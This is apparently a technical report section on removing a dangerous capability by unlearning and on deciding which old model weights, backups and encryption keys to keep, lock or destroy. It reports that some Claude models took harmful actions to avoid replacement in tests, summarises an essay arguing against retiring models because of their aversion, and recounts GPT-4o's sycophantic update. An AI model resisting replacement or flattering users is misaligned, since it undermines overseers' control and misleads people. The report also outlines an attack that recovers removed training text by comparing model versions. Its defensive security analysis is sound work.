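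Each compressed file needs its own test, because the compression method and the number of bits can both change the result. Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, can also remove small unlearning changes. If no four-bit version passes, the company could serve an eight-bit version, which is twice as large, until it finds a removal method that survives four-bit compression.

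### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Whether engineers can rebuild a derived model depends mostly on what its makers kept.

| Derived model | How to rebuild it from the treated version | What can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized or pruned | Repeat the compression | Rounding undoes the unlearning |
| Fine-tuned | Repeat the fine-tuning | The training data is gone or teaches the capability |
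| Adapter on the old model | Attach it to the treated version, or retrain it | The combination works badly or restores the capability |
| Merged | Repeat the merge with treated versions of every parent that had the capability | A parent is unknown or belongs to someone else |
| Distilled | Distil again from the treated version | The cost, or missing training prompts |

Fine-tuning can restore a capability even when everyone follows the plan. Khan and Sohel found that 50 steps of further training raised accuracy on the unwanted questions from 2.8% to 43.6%. The data the company uses to repeat the fine-tuning of a customer-service model probably contains nothing about industrial controllers. But the documents that make a model useful to security analysts may also teach it to write attack code. The company would have to remove those documents before fine-tuning or apply unlearning again afterward.

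When the fine-tuning data is missing, engineers can try to transfer what the old model learned from it:

W_new = W_treated + (W_fine-tuned − W_original)

If a weight was 0.50 in the original, 0.47 in the treated version and 0.53 in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning added 0.03, so the new value is 0.47 + 0.03 = 0.50. The calculation takes minutes, but it depends on the two changes not interfering with each other, and engineers must test the result as they would any new model. It also requires the original weights, so engineers should finish such transfers before deleting those weights.

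Merging weakens unlearning unless every merged model has undergone it. An equal merge of two models averages their weights, so if unlearning moved a weight by 0.009 in one of them, the merged model keeps 0.0045 of that change, which rounding can remove more easily. If the other model is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, averaging pulls the weights halfway back towards the untreated version.

A distilled model may share no weights with the original, in which case engineers can't transfer the original's weight changes to it. They can distil it again or run an unlearning method on it directly. Treating a derived model individually also makes sense when its makers have lost the data or settings they used to produce it, but the team then has to choose a method and repeat all the tests for that model.

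Engineers should replace each model before the models derived from it. If a four-bit model came from a fine-tuned model, they rebuild and test the fine-tuned model before compressing it. Until they are replaced, derived models that serve customers remain as exposed as the main model was, so the company should take the most dangerous ones offline in the meantime. Some will have few users and no surviving training records, and withdrawing them permanently takes less work than treating them.

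## Deciding which older versions to keep

After the hypothetical company updates its service and rebuilds its derived models, customers can no longer reach the old weights. But 26 untreated copies remain, and all except the first four training checkpoints can still write attack code. The company therefore needs a specific reason for each copy it keeps.

### What an untreated copy is useful for

The most immediate reason to keep an earlier version is so that engineers can return to it if the update is faulty and the treated version starts failing at ordinary work. They usually need this fallback less after a few weeks of normal service, and an older or smaller model that never had the capability may work just as well.

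Investigators may need the exact version that was running when something went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began praising users for almost anything, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, according to a 2026 Chinese report by QbitAI (量子位) on the campaign to save the model, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*. Investigators studying why that version behaved as it did need its weights, because the versions before and after it behaved differently.

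Lawsuits can make this need a legal duty. QbitAI also reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and that seven suits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, which could include a model's weights. The company would also need to keep the filters and standing instructions that ran with the model, since the weights alone would not reproduce what users saw.

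Researchers use old models to measure progress, and most of the unlearning experiments described earlier needed the original model for comparison. A company may also want to offer the capability to a few vetted customers, such as firms that test industrial controllers for weaknesses. Those customers need a running copy of the older model, unless the company trained the capability into a removable module.

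Proving that unlearning happened can require the original too. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way for a company to give people evidence that it has removed their data. The company takes text from the deleted data and compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token:

gap = average of (log p_original − log p_treated) over the tokens

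If the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the treated version gives it 0.01, the gap in log probability is log 50, or about 3.9 per token. A large gap on the deleted data and a small one on the data the company kept is evidence of unlearning. To calculate these gaps, the company needs the original model or a record of its scores on both sets of texts.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods and found that three mostly left too small a gap, so they added a training step to widen it. They then keep the original model in daily use to draft each answer, while software rejects any draft with a large gap and requests another without the rejected words. This improved performance on the remaining data for nine of the eleven methods. But a company that used it to control a dangerous capability would be running the original model's weights for every customer, with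 only the rejection software to block that capability.

These uses need different files, for different lengths of time:

| Reason to keep a copy | What it requires | When the reason ends | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a faulty update | The last release | After a trial period | A model that never had the capability |
| Incident investigation | The exact version involved | When investigators finish | Logs, for some questions |
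| Legal evidence | The exact version, with its filters and instructions | When the company's lawyers release it | Rarely any |
| Research | One copy on a controlled machine | When the project ends | The treated version or a smaller model |
| Vetted users | A running copy | When the company ends their access | A removable module |
| Evidence of unlearning | The original | When the checks are complete | The original's saved scores |
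| Concern for users or models | One stored copy | Possibly never | The treated version, on some views |

### Anthropic's promise

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly. The promise also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, and lasts for at least the lifetime of the company.

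Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping older models. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears. Researchers can still learn from old models. The fourth reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them and keeps a record of their answers, but has not promised to act on the preferences they express.

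Anthropic still retires old models because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. When it retires a model, the public normally loses access but the company keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes the retirement of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in mid-June 2026 as a test of the policy.

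A "retired" model can still be in service, so a retirement date does not show that customers have lost access to a capability. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but said in February, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that all paying users of its chat service could still use it. Developers could request access through the API, which connects their software to the model, and Anthropic intended to approve requests liberally. Anthropic made this exception because many users and researchers valued the model's character, and it made no similar promise for other models.

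A developer can remove a capability from service and still keep the original weights. Suppose Anthropic found a dangerous capability in a released Claude model, applied unlearning and moved every customer to the treated version. It could keep the original in storage and truthfully say that no customer could reach the capability. To claim that it had removed the capability everywhere, it would have to name the stored original as an exception.

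Anthropic's published promise has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It still allows Anthropic to keep fewer copies, because one copy of each released model would satisfy it. It does not require keeping training checkpoints or a long series of backups.

### Whether the promise should have exceptions

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström accepts that old models benefit users and researchers and that some caution about model welfare is reasonable. But he objects that someone might discover, after a model has been in use for some time, that it can help build biological weapons, attack computer systems or improve itself. The developer would then need to be able to shut the model down quickly, and keeping its weights could be reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic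 should not have promised to preserve model weights.

He also rejects the idea of preserving weights so that models have less reason to resist shutdown. He argues that if a developer needs a policy to avoid provoking a model into dangerous behaviour, it should not have built and released that model. This is a good argument against relying on the promise to preserve weights for safety. It has little bearing on models that developers have already released, for which even a modest reduction in risk may be worth the small cost of storage.

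*Model weight preservation*, a later essay on the welfare of digital minds, calls Anthropic's promise a welcome precedent but doubts that it helps models directly. It compares the weights to a person's DNA. If scientists kept your DNA and later used it to create people who lived happy lives, you would not have survived as one of them. The comparison is imperfect because weights hold most of a model's psychology, while DNA does not hold a person's. But the essay argues that even an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not mean that you had survived.

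If models have interests, those interests may belong to something other than the stored file, such as a model running on a particular machine or the series of computations behind one conversation. Keeping the file would then do little for them, and preserving all the hardware would cost far too much. A model that reasoned this way might not find the promise to keep the file reassuring, which would also weaken Anthropic's safety argument.

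The essay calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling" and favors a promise with safety exceptions. It argues that such a promise would also be more credible, because few people would believe a company's promise to keep even a catastrophically dangerous model. This position seems better, because an exception for severe danger would leave the promise intact for almost every model, and the company would not have to choose between breaking its word and keeping a dangerous model.

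The essay also raises the possibility that slightly changed weights preserve about as much of what matters in a model's survival as an exact copy. The author asked instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they reported preferring modification to exact preservation. These answers are weak evidence because a model's replies depend heavily on how someone asks. But if the idea is right, a company that preserves models for their own sake could keep the version that has undergone unlearning and delete the original.

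In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to taking models out of service at all. She wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that had not reviewed the published version. The essay cites the group's data as evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. Newer models are less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. To meet her objection, a company would have to keep a model running, even one with a dangerous capability, rather than store it in a locked archive.

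### What other developers have said

OpenAI's developer documentation classifies models as active, deprecated or shut down. It defines a shut-down model as one that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", which concerns access and does not mention the stored weights. Customers normally get a minimum period of notice before a model is retired, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons. A company removing a dangerous capability needs a rule like that, because customers could otherwise keep using the capability for months.

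OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after paying users complained. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. According to Tom's Guide, some business customers could use the model inside customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. In October, QbitAI reported that OpenAI would withdraw the oldest API version on 23 October and that other versions were still available. If OpenAI had been removing a dangerous capability, it would have needed to check ChatGPT, the customized versions and each API version separately.

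Users have asked OpenAI for less and less. The largest petition, with 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, called for GPT-4o to stay available. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February, asked OpenAI to release the weights under a non-commercial research licence. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, a public promise not to delete them. QbitAI says OpenAI had not responded.

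The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI's August 2024 assessment had rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy as low. But that assessment predates the version the coalition wants. Häggström also points out that users have often discovered new capabilities months after a model's release. A developer that has underestimated a model can correct the mistake while it controls the weights, but it could never change or recall published copies.

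Publishing a model's weights is one way to preserve it. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites xAI, which released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Anthropic's approach remains unusual. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos* that other leading laboratories take concerns about model welfare much less seriously.

### How the risk grows with the number of copies

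Any stored copy can leak. An outsider may break into the storage system, or an employee with access may take a file. An engineer may also load an old file by mistake.

Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, and that what happens to one copy has no effect on the others. The chance of losing at least one of n copies is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Untreated copies | Chance of a loss in one year | Chance of a loss in 20 years |
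|---|---|---|
| 89, before the update | 8.5% | 83% |
| 26, after the update | 2.6% | 41% |
| 2, in a locked archive | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk. Cutting the copies from 26 to 2 reduces the yearly risk about 13-fold. The last column matters for a promise that lasts as long as the company does, because even a small yearly risk builds up over decades.

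Some copies are more likely to leak than others. A researcher's copy on a laptop might have a 2% chance of leaking each year, about the same as 20 well-kept backups combined, at 0.1% each. The company should look for its worst-protected copies first.

Copies are rarely independent either. Suppose one administrator account can open all 26, and the chance that someone steals its password in a given year is 1%. The total yearly risk becomes:

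1 − 0.99 × 0.999²⁶ ≈ 3.5%

If the company deletes 24 copies but leaves the account as it is, the risk falls only to about 1.2%, well above the 0.2% in the table. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the account, so the company can reduce it by splitting the account's powers, but deleting one of the last two copies would barely help.

Shared access does not always raise the risk above the formula's answer. If the only danger were a single event with a 0.1% chance of exposing every copy, the risk would be 0.1% whether there were 2 copies or 89. The formula leaves out the number of separate ways the copies could be exposed, which can matter more than the number of files.

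### What both versions reveal together

An old version can also reveal more when someone compares it with the new one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on several collections of text. They then made the new versions by repeating the fine-tuning without a tenth of the text, which is exact unlearning of the omitted fine-tuning data.

The two versions differ mainly in whether they trained on those passages. Where the old version finds a continuation much more likely than the new one does, the difference is a clue to the removed text. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first part of each passage and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest word for word:

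| Model and text | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, biology papers from the WMDP collection | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, the same collection | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Phi-1.5, BBC news | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, BBC news | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

For Phi-1.5 on the biology papers, using both versions succeeded nearly three times as often as using the old version alone. The advantage was smaller for Llama 2. In tests with Phi-1.5, it also shrank as the old version memorized more of the text, because that version could then reproduce more of it on its own.

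The attack depends on strong assumptions. In most of the tests, the attacker already had half of each sentence, and the models had recently been fine-tuned on the text for two or three passes. Text from early in pretraining may be harder to recover. The attacker also needs each version's next-word probabilities, either computed from the weights or returned by an API.

Someone who saved those probabilities before the unlearning does not need the old weights. A company that deletes the original model and keeps only its scores as evidence of unlearning should protect the scores too, although scores for a few chosen words reveal less than the full output.

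Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Adding noise during training worked better, but enough noise to largely stop the attack left the model hardly more useful than it was before fine-tuning.

These results concern the wording of training texts. A thief who wants a skill can get it from the old model alone. The papers were on general biology, although they came from the same collection as the WMDP test. If the company used unlearning to protect people's data, it should restrict access to an old copy more tightly from the day the new version becomes public, because the old copy becomes more revealing then.

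### Controlling the copies that stay

RAND's report on protecting weights recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored, restricted-access systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Two sites are usually enough for an archive not in daily use, because a copy survives if a fire or disk failure destroys the other. Neither site should be part of the model registry or the standby systems. The archived file's hash should also stay off the loading software's approved list, so nobody can redeploy the file by mistake.

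The company should encrypt the files and store the keys elsewhere, under different administrators, so that an intruder who gets into the storage system finds only unreadable data. Each site needs its own key, or one stolen key would open both copies. The company can also divide a key among three people so that any two can rebuild it. No one can then open the files alone, and the company can still open them if one of the three leaves.

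Opening the file should require approval from two people. Suppose ten employees can approve access, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. If one approval is enough, there is about a 1% chance each year that somebody could misuse the archive. If two are required, at least two of the ten must fail in the same year, and the chance falls to about 0.0045%. As with the copies, this assumes the failures are independent. The rule gives no protection if an administrator can create a second account and approve their own request.

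When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to the weights required authorization from two people. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, such a limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, an 800 GB file takes more than seven days to copy. The four-bit version would take less than two days, which is a good reason not to archive it.

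The company should keep the archive's access logs on a separate machine, where the storage administrators cannot edit them. An archive should be used so rarely that staff can investigate each log entry. Researchers and investigators rarely need the model file itself. They can query the old model on an isolated machine and take away only the answers, which leaves no extra copy of the model on a workstation. The answers also need protection because they may contain attack code.

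Every file also needs a named owner who can explain why it exists, and a review date. The hypothetical company might keep two of its 13 backups as archive copies, keep one early checkpoint and schedule the other 23 files for deletion. Its records might look like this:

| File | Copies | Has the capability? | Reason | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated release | 2, at separate sites | Yes | Evidence for a lawsuit | Head of legal | In 3 months |
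| Fourth training checkpoint | 1 | Not in tests | Starting point for future removals | Head of training | In 12 months |

At each review, the owner has to show that the reason for keeping the file still applies. If nobody renews the file, the company should delete it, unless its lawyers confirm they still need it. Without that rule, a copy kept for a three-month investigation can stay for years, because nobody wants to be the person who deleted something important. A company that has promised to keep its released models, as Anthropic has, cannot delete one after a review, but the owner can still check who has access, replace old keys and ask whether the model is more dangerous than anyone knew when it was stored.

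## Deleting or locking backups

The hypothetical company has scheduled 23 untreated files for deletion, and 11 of them are weekly backups. Engineers can delete the checkpoints and the four-bit version one by one. The backups are harder to delete because each contains much more than the model, and the company may have stored them in a form that no one can change.

### Why backups are hard to change

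Backup software usually copies a whole system, so the weights end up in the same snapshot as databases, logs and settings. Google Cloud, for example, takes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of its own active systems and overwrites them after a fixed period. To remove one file, engineers would have to unpack the snapshot, delete the file and write everything else back. A mistake could ruin a copy that the company would need after a fire or disk failure.

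Many companies also lock their backups to protect them from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. A lock stops people from altering or deleting a file for a set period. In Amazon S3's governance mode, staff with a special permission can remove the lock. In its compliance mode, according to AWS, no user can delete the file during that period, including the root user who controls the account. Users can extend the period but not shorten it. AWS says the only way to delete such a file early is to delete the entire account. That is practical only if the account contains nothing but backups of the model.

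Backup systems also save space through deduplication, which stores identical blocks of data only once. If 13 weekly backups contain the same 800 GB model, separate copies would take up 10.4 TB, but a deduplicated system needs little more than 800 GB. Each backup is mostly a list of references to shared blocks, so deleting 12 of the 13 removes none of the model, because the last list still needs every block. Incremental backups, which record only what has changed since an earlier backup, can cause a similar problem. If a backup made after unlearning builds on a full backup from before it, the software has to keep the older one too.

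A company can avoid most of these difficulties by backing up its weights separately from everything else, with their own lock period and encryption key. It has to arrange this before it makes the backups.

The company has five options for a backup that already exists:

| Option | What it guarantees | How it can fail | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it now | Ordinary requests no longer return the backup | A lock, an old version, a recovery period or shared blocks preserve it | The system refuses the request, lists another version or frees little space |
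| Wait for it to expire | The backup disappears on a known date, if the rules work | A legal hold, an archive rule or a fault extends its life | The backup list includes a file past its date |
| Destroy its encryption key | Nobody can read the file, even in a locked backup | A copy of the key survives | A test restore succeeds, but a hidden key gives no sign |
| Destroy the hardware | Nobody can read that drive or tape | Large fragments survive, or another drive has the same data | Inspection finds the fragments, but not the other drive |
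| Keep it under restricted use | Staff who follow the rules will not load it | A thief takes it, or someone restores it in an emergency | Access logs record it, if the person used a monitored route |

### Immediate deletion

A delete command often only marks the space as free, and the contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. When a customer asks Google Cloud to delete data, the request may first start a recovery period of up to 30 days, in case the customer made a mistake. Removal from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Backups may still contain the data after that, and Google Cloud commits to finishing the whole process within about 180 days.

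The current US guidance on erasing storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized it in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. It now leaves most device-specific techniques to other standards, but still includes guidance on destroying encryption keys because that method works on all encrypted storage.

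In the draft from July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three levels of erasure. Clearing prevents someone from recovering the data through the device's normal interface. Purging prevents recovery even by a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the device usable. Destroying does this too, and also makes the device useless for storage. A file that a customer can still restore for 30 days has not even been cleared.

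Overwriting a drive may not purge it either. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space that offers its user only 900 GB. The other 124 GB can contain old data, and ordinary write commands may not reach it. That space could hold about 15% of the company's model. A fragment of a weights file is not a working model, but someone who also has the treated version might be able to fill in the missing parts from it, because unlearning often changes the weights very little. The company should therefore use the drive's dedicated purge command if it has one.

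### Waiting for backups to expire

The company keeps each weekly backup for 13 weeks, or 13 × 7 = 91 days. If the system made a backup just before engineers finished the removal on day 0, that backup expires on day 91. If it is stored with Google Cloud, the provider's own deletion period starts then:

91 + 180 = 271 days

More generally:

last possible day = day of the last backup with an untreated file + retention period + provider's deletion period

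Engineers can easily overlook the company's old checkpoints, which also have the capability and may be in storage that gets backed up. If engineers leave the checkpoints in backed-up storage until day 30, backups from that month contain the capability even though every replica runs the treated version.

| Situation | When the company's last copy expires | When the provider must have finished |
|---|---|---|
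| A weekly backup made just before the removal | Day 91 | Day 271 |
| Old checkpoints stay in backed-up storage until day 30 | Day 121 | Day 301 |
| A legal hold on the last weekly backup ends after two years | Day 730 | Day 910 |
| A yearly archive made just before the removal lasts seven years | Day 2,555 | Day 2,735 |

In the first case, the company could say from day 92 that its weekly backups no longer contain the capability. It would have to wait until day 272 to include its storage provider in that claim. The 180 days are a maximum, and files in Google Cloud Storage may become unreadable sooner because Google Cloud also deletes their encryption keys.

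A legal hold is a lock that stays in place until someone removes it, as HPE's *Object Lock* explains. AWS recommends its version when a customer does not know how long to keep a file, so engineers may find holds that have nothing to do with a lawsuit. They should ask whoever placed each hold what it is for. If a lawsuit concerns only the emails in a snapshot, the company's lawyers may agree to preserve the emails separately and let the snapshot expire.

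Yearly archives deserve more attention than their number suggests. If all 13 weekly backups expire on schedule, 13 remain in the first week, 12 in the second and 1 in the last:

13 + 12 + … + 1 = 91 backup-weeks, or 1.75 backup-years

At the invented risk of 0.1% per copy per year used earlier, the chance of a leak from all the weekly backups combined is about 0.18%. One yearly archive kept for seven years has a risk of about 0.7%, roughly four times as high. The archive is also easier to forget, because a different team may manage it.

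A backup can remain after its expiry date even if nobody decided to keep it. Google warns users that maintenance, outages, bugs and failures in its procedures can delay deletion. On day 92 the company should therefore list the backups that still exist, including those with holds, and investigate any that should have been deleted.

### Destroying the encryption key

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that the operation itself typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the data is. They also say it may be the only way to purge cloud storage, because customers cannot reach the drives. It works on locked backups too, because the lock protects the encrypted file but not the key.

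A common arrangement uses two keys:

1. Before the weights go into a backup, software creates a random data key and encrypts them with it.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key. The backup stores the encrypted data key beside the weights.
3. When engineers restore the backup, the service decrypts the data key, and the software uses it to decrypt the weights.
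4. To erase the weights, the company destroys the wrapping key. The data key in the backup can then no longer be decrypted.

The old weights need an encryption key that protects nothing else. If one key covers a whole snapshot, destroying it also destroys the customer records and logs in that snapshot, so the company is unlikely to do it. If the old and treated versions share a key, destroying it makes both unreadable. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (2024), from the storage industry association SNIA, described drives that can encrypt each file with its own key, so that an owner can erase one person's data and leave everyone else's.

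For a model, one key for each version is usually enough. Destroying that key makes all the backups of the old version unreadable at once. The system can also still deduplicate the backups, which it could not do if each had a different key. Before destroying the key, the company has to make its two archive copies readable with separate keys, or it will lose them too. It also needs its own record of which files depend on which key, because AWS does not keep one.

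Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if someone turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. An unencrypted copy may still be on the drive, and destroying the key would not remove it.

#### How long keys last

Cloud providers delay destroying keys because a mistake would be permanent. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. Nobody can use the key during the wait, but an authorized person can cancel the deletion. Until the wait ends, the company should treat the backup as only locked and restrict who can cancel.

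Google Cloud also has a default wait of 30 days. Customers can choose between 1 and 120 days for keys they create there, as Google Cloud announced when it introduced the option. The provider's key service makes its own backups, and according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, a destroyed key takes another 45 days to disappear from all of Google's systems:

30 + 45 = 75 days with the default wait

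1 + 45 = 46 days with the shortest wait

Both are shorter than the 91 days for an ordinary expiry, and much shorter than the 271 days including the provider's deletion period. But customers normally have to set the wait when they create the key, so a company that wants the shortest wait has to plan ahead.

Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key before destroying it and watching the logs for failed attempts to use it. These attempts may come from a forgotten standby system or a research job that still needs the old model. If a process that uses the key runs once a quarter, engineers should wait until it has run.

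#### How a surviving key defeats the erasure

Anyone with the encrypted backup and a copy of the key can still read the weights. Keys are also much easier to copy than weights. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so an employee could write it on paper. Storage scans that look for large files will not find a copied key.

Copies of a key can survive in several places. Customers who replicate an AWS key to other regions have to delete every replica before they can delete the main key. When customers keep a key in a dedicated cluster of security hardware, AWS tries to delete it from the cluster but leaves it in the cluster's backups, which they have to delete separately. If a customer uses an external key manager, deleting the key at AWS does not affect the original. If the company has split the key among three people, as described earlier, at least two of them have to destroy their parts.

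Whether a company can restore a deleted key that it created itself and imported can depend on the provider. At Google Cloud, the company can restore a destroyed key by importing the same key material again. At AWS, this works if the company deleted only the key material. But if it deleted the whole key record for a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, importing the material again does not restore access to the old files. Engineers who move from one provider to the other could easily assume that an erasure is permanent when it isn't.

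After the wait, engineers should try to restore one of the backups. If the restore works, a usable key still exists. If it fails, the backup can't be restored in the normal way, but a copy could still exist elsewhere. AWS logs both the request to delete a key and the deletion itself. These logs help to document what the company did, but proving that no copy survives is harder.

### Destroying the hardware

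A company that owns its tapes or drives can physically destroy them. This makes the most sense for a yearly archive on tape, or for a failed drive that no longer accepts commands. Cloud customers do not control the drives, so they cannot do this. SNIA's *Storage Security Shake Up* lists a separate standard for erasing cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

Modern drives pack data so densely that a small fragment can contain a lot of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing drives for all but the least sensitive data, which leaves melting, burning or completely breaking down the drive. They warn that parts of a bent or punctured drive can still be readable. Degaussing, which erases a magnetic drive with a strong magnetic field, does not reliably erase flash memory and may be too weak for newer magnetic drives.

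Google Cloud crushes or shreds drives that it cannot erase, and cites the 2014 version of the NIST guidance. Crushing and shredding look weak by the standard of the 2025 draft. But Google's drives also use full-disk encryption, so a readable fragment should contain only encrypted data. A company that shreds unencrypted backup tapes does not have this protection.

Destroying one drive removes everything on it, including data the company may need. It leaves copies on other drives intact, and storage systems routinely spread a file across several drives. To remove every copy, engineers need a record of where each block of the file was stored. Without that record, they have to destroy the whole storage system.

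### Personal data in backups

Companies have faced a similar problem for years when people ask them to erase personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, examined how they handle these requests in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action: Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (EDPB, 2026). Thirty-two authorities took part, nine by running formal investigations and 23 by collecting information, and 764 organizations answered a questionnaire.

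Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no specific procedure for deleting data from backups and relied on automatic deletion or on the backups' normal retention period. Others said they could not change part of a backup because they had to preserve it as a whole. One authority found organizations deleting data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to tell whether they met the legal duty to erase "without undue delay". Each authority chose which organizations to contact, so the results cannot show how common these problems are across Europe.

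The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because the backup protects people's data if ransomware or another incident damages the main system. An organization that leaves its backups unchanged should record erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores. The report also recommends that organizations check that erasure has worked and be able to demonstrate it. It sets no limit on how long backups may be kept, and suggests that the EDPB could issue guidance on this.

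The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar approach. Its *Right to erasure* requires organizations to take steps to erase data from backups as well as live systems, but lets them put the data "beyond use" if they cannot overwrite it immediately. The organization may keep the backup only until its normal replacement date, must not use the data for anything else and must tell people clearly what will happen to it. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance on the deletion* (2012) describes guidance from that year that already required organizations to give nobody else access to the data, protect it and commit to deleting it when they could.

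Poland's authority appears stricter. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* quotes the authority as saying in its November 2025 bulletin that organizations must delete the data from backups too, and should choose backup systems that allow this. A company operating in several countries cannot assume that restricted use will satisfy every regulator.

### What carries over to capabilities

The EDPB's advice about restored systems is useful here, although these rules concern personal data and do not require anyone to remove a dangerous capability. A company can keep a list of untreated versions outside its backups and check every restored system against it before the system serves users. It should also back up the treated version, since rerunning the unlearning after a disaster would take time and produce a new model that needs testing. The ICO's requirement for a fixed replacement date is also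 worth copying, because it prevents backups under restricted use from being kept permanently.

The ICO's view of the risk from backups does not apply to models with severe capabilities. It considers a backup unlikely to pose a significant risk to people if the organization only stores it until its scheduled replacement, although it says this depends on the context. That is often reasonable for a customer's old address. But a thief who steals a model that can attack industrial controllers can use it against people who never had any contact with the company, even if the company's own staff never touched the backup. For severe capabilities, restricted use should therefore be a temporary measure until a lock expires or a key is gone.

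If the 11 weekly backups have a key that protects nothing else, the company should destroy it as soon as the two archive copies have their own keys. It should still let the encrypted files expire on schedule, in case a copy of the old key turns up. If the backups have no such key, engineers can delete the unlocked ones immediately, but they would have to restrict access to the locked ones and monitor them for up to 91 days, or longer if someone has placed a hold.

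## Rolling back and restoring without bringing the capability back

Software teams keep the previous version of a service so that they can return to it if an update goes wrong. That version is a safe fallback because it has already served customers without serious trouble. After an unlearning update, though, the previous version still has the capability. If the company keeps that version ready to load, one command can undo the removal, but if the company deletes it, engineers have nothing to return to when the treated version breaks.

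### What developers have rolled back

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented rollback of a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

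The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update. Unlearning could damage a model just as unexpectedly, so more testing reduces the need for a fallback but doesn't remove it.

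In spring 2026 Anthropic reversed two changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. Both changes were to settings or instructions, not the model's weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to make answers faster, then restored it on 7 April after users complained. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, but dropped the instruction four days later because wider tests showed a 3% fall in quality. Between the two reversals, engineers fixed a bug that kept erasing the model's record of its own reasoning.

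The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. A company that had just released an unlearned model could easily blame the unlearning and restore the old weights, which would bring the capability back without fixing the fault. Engineers should therefore rule out prompts, settings and caches first. Changing the prompt, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, can also give them time without restoring any old weights.

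Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the reasoning change. It had a similar problem in 2025, when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers between August and early September. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A fallback the company keeps for only a week may be gone before anyone knows they need it.

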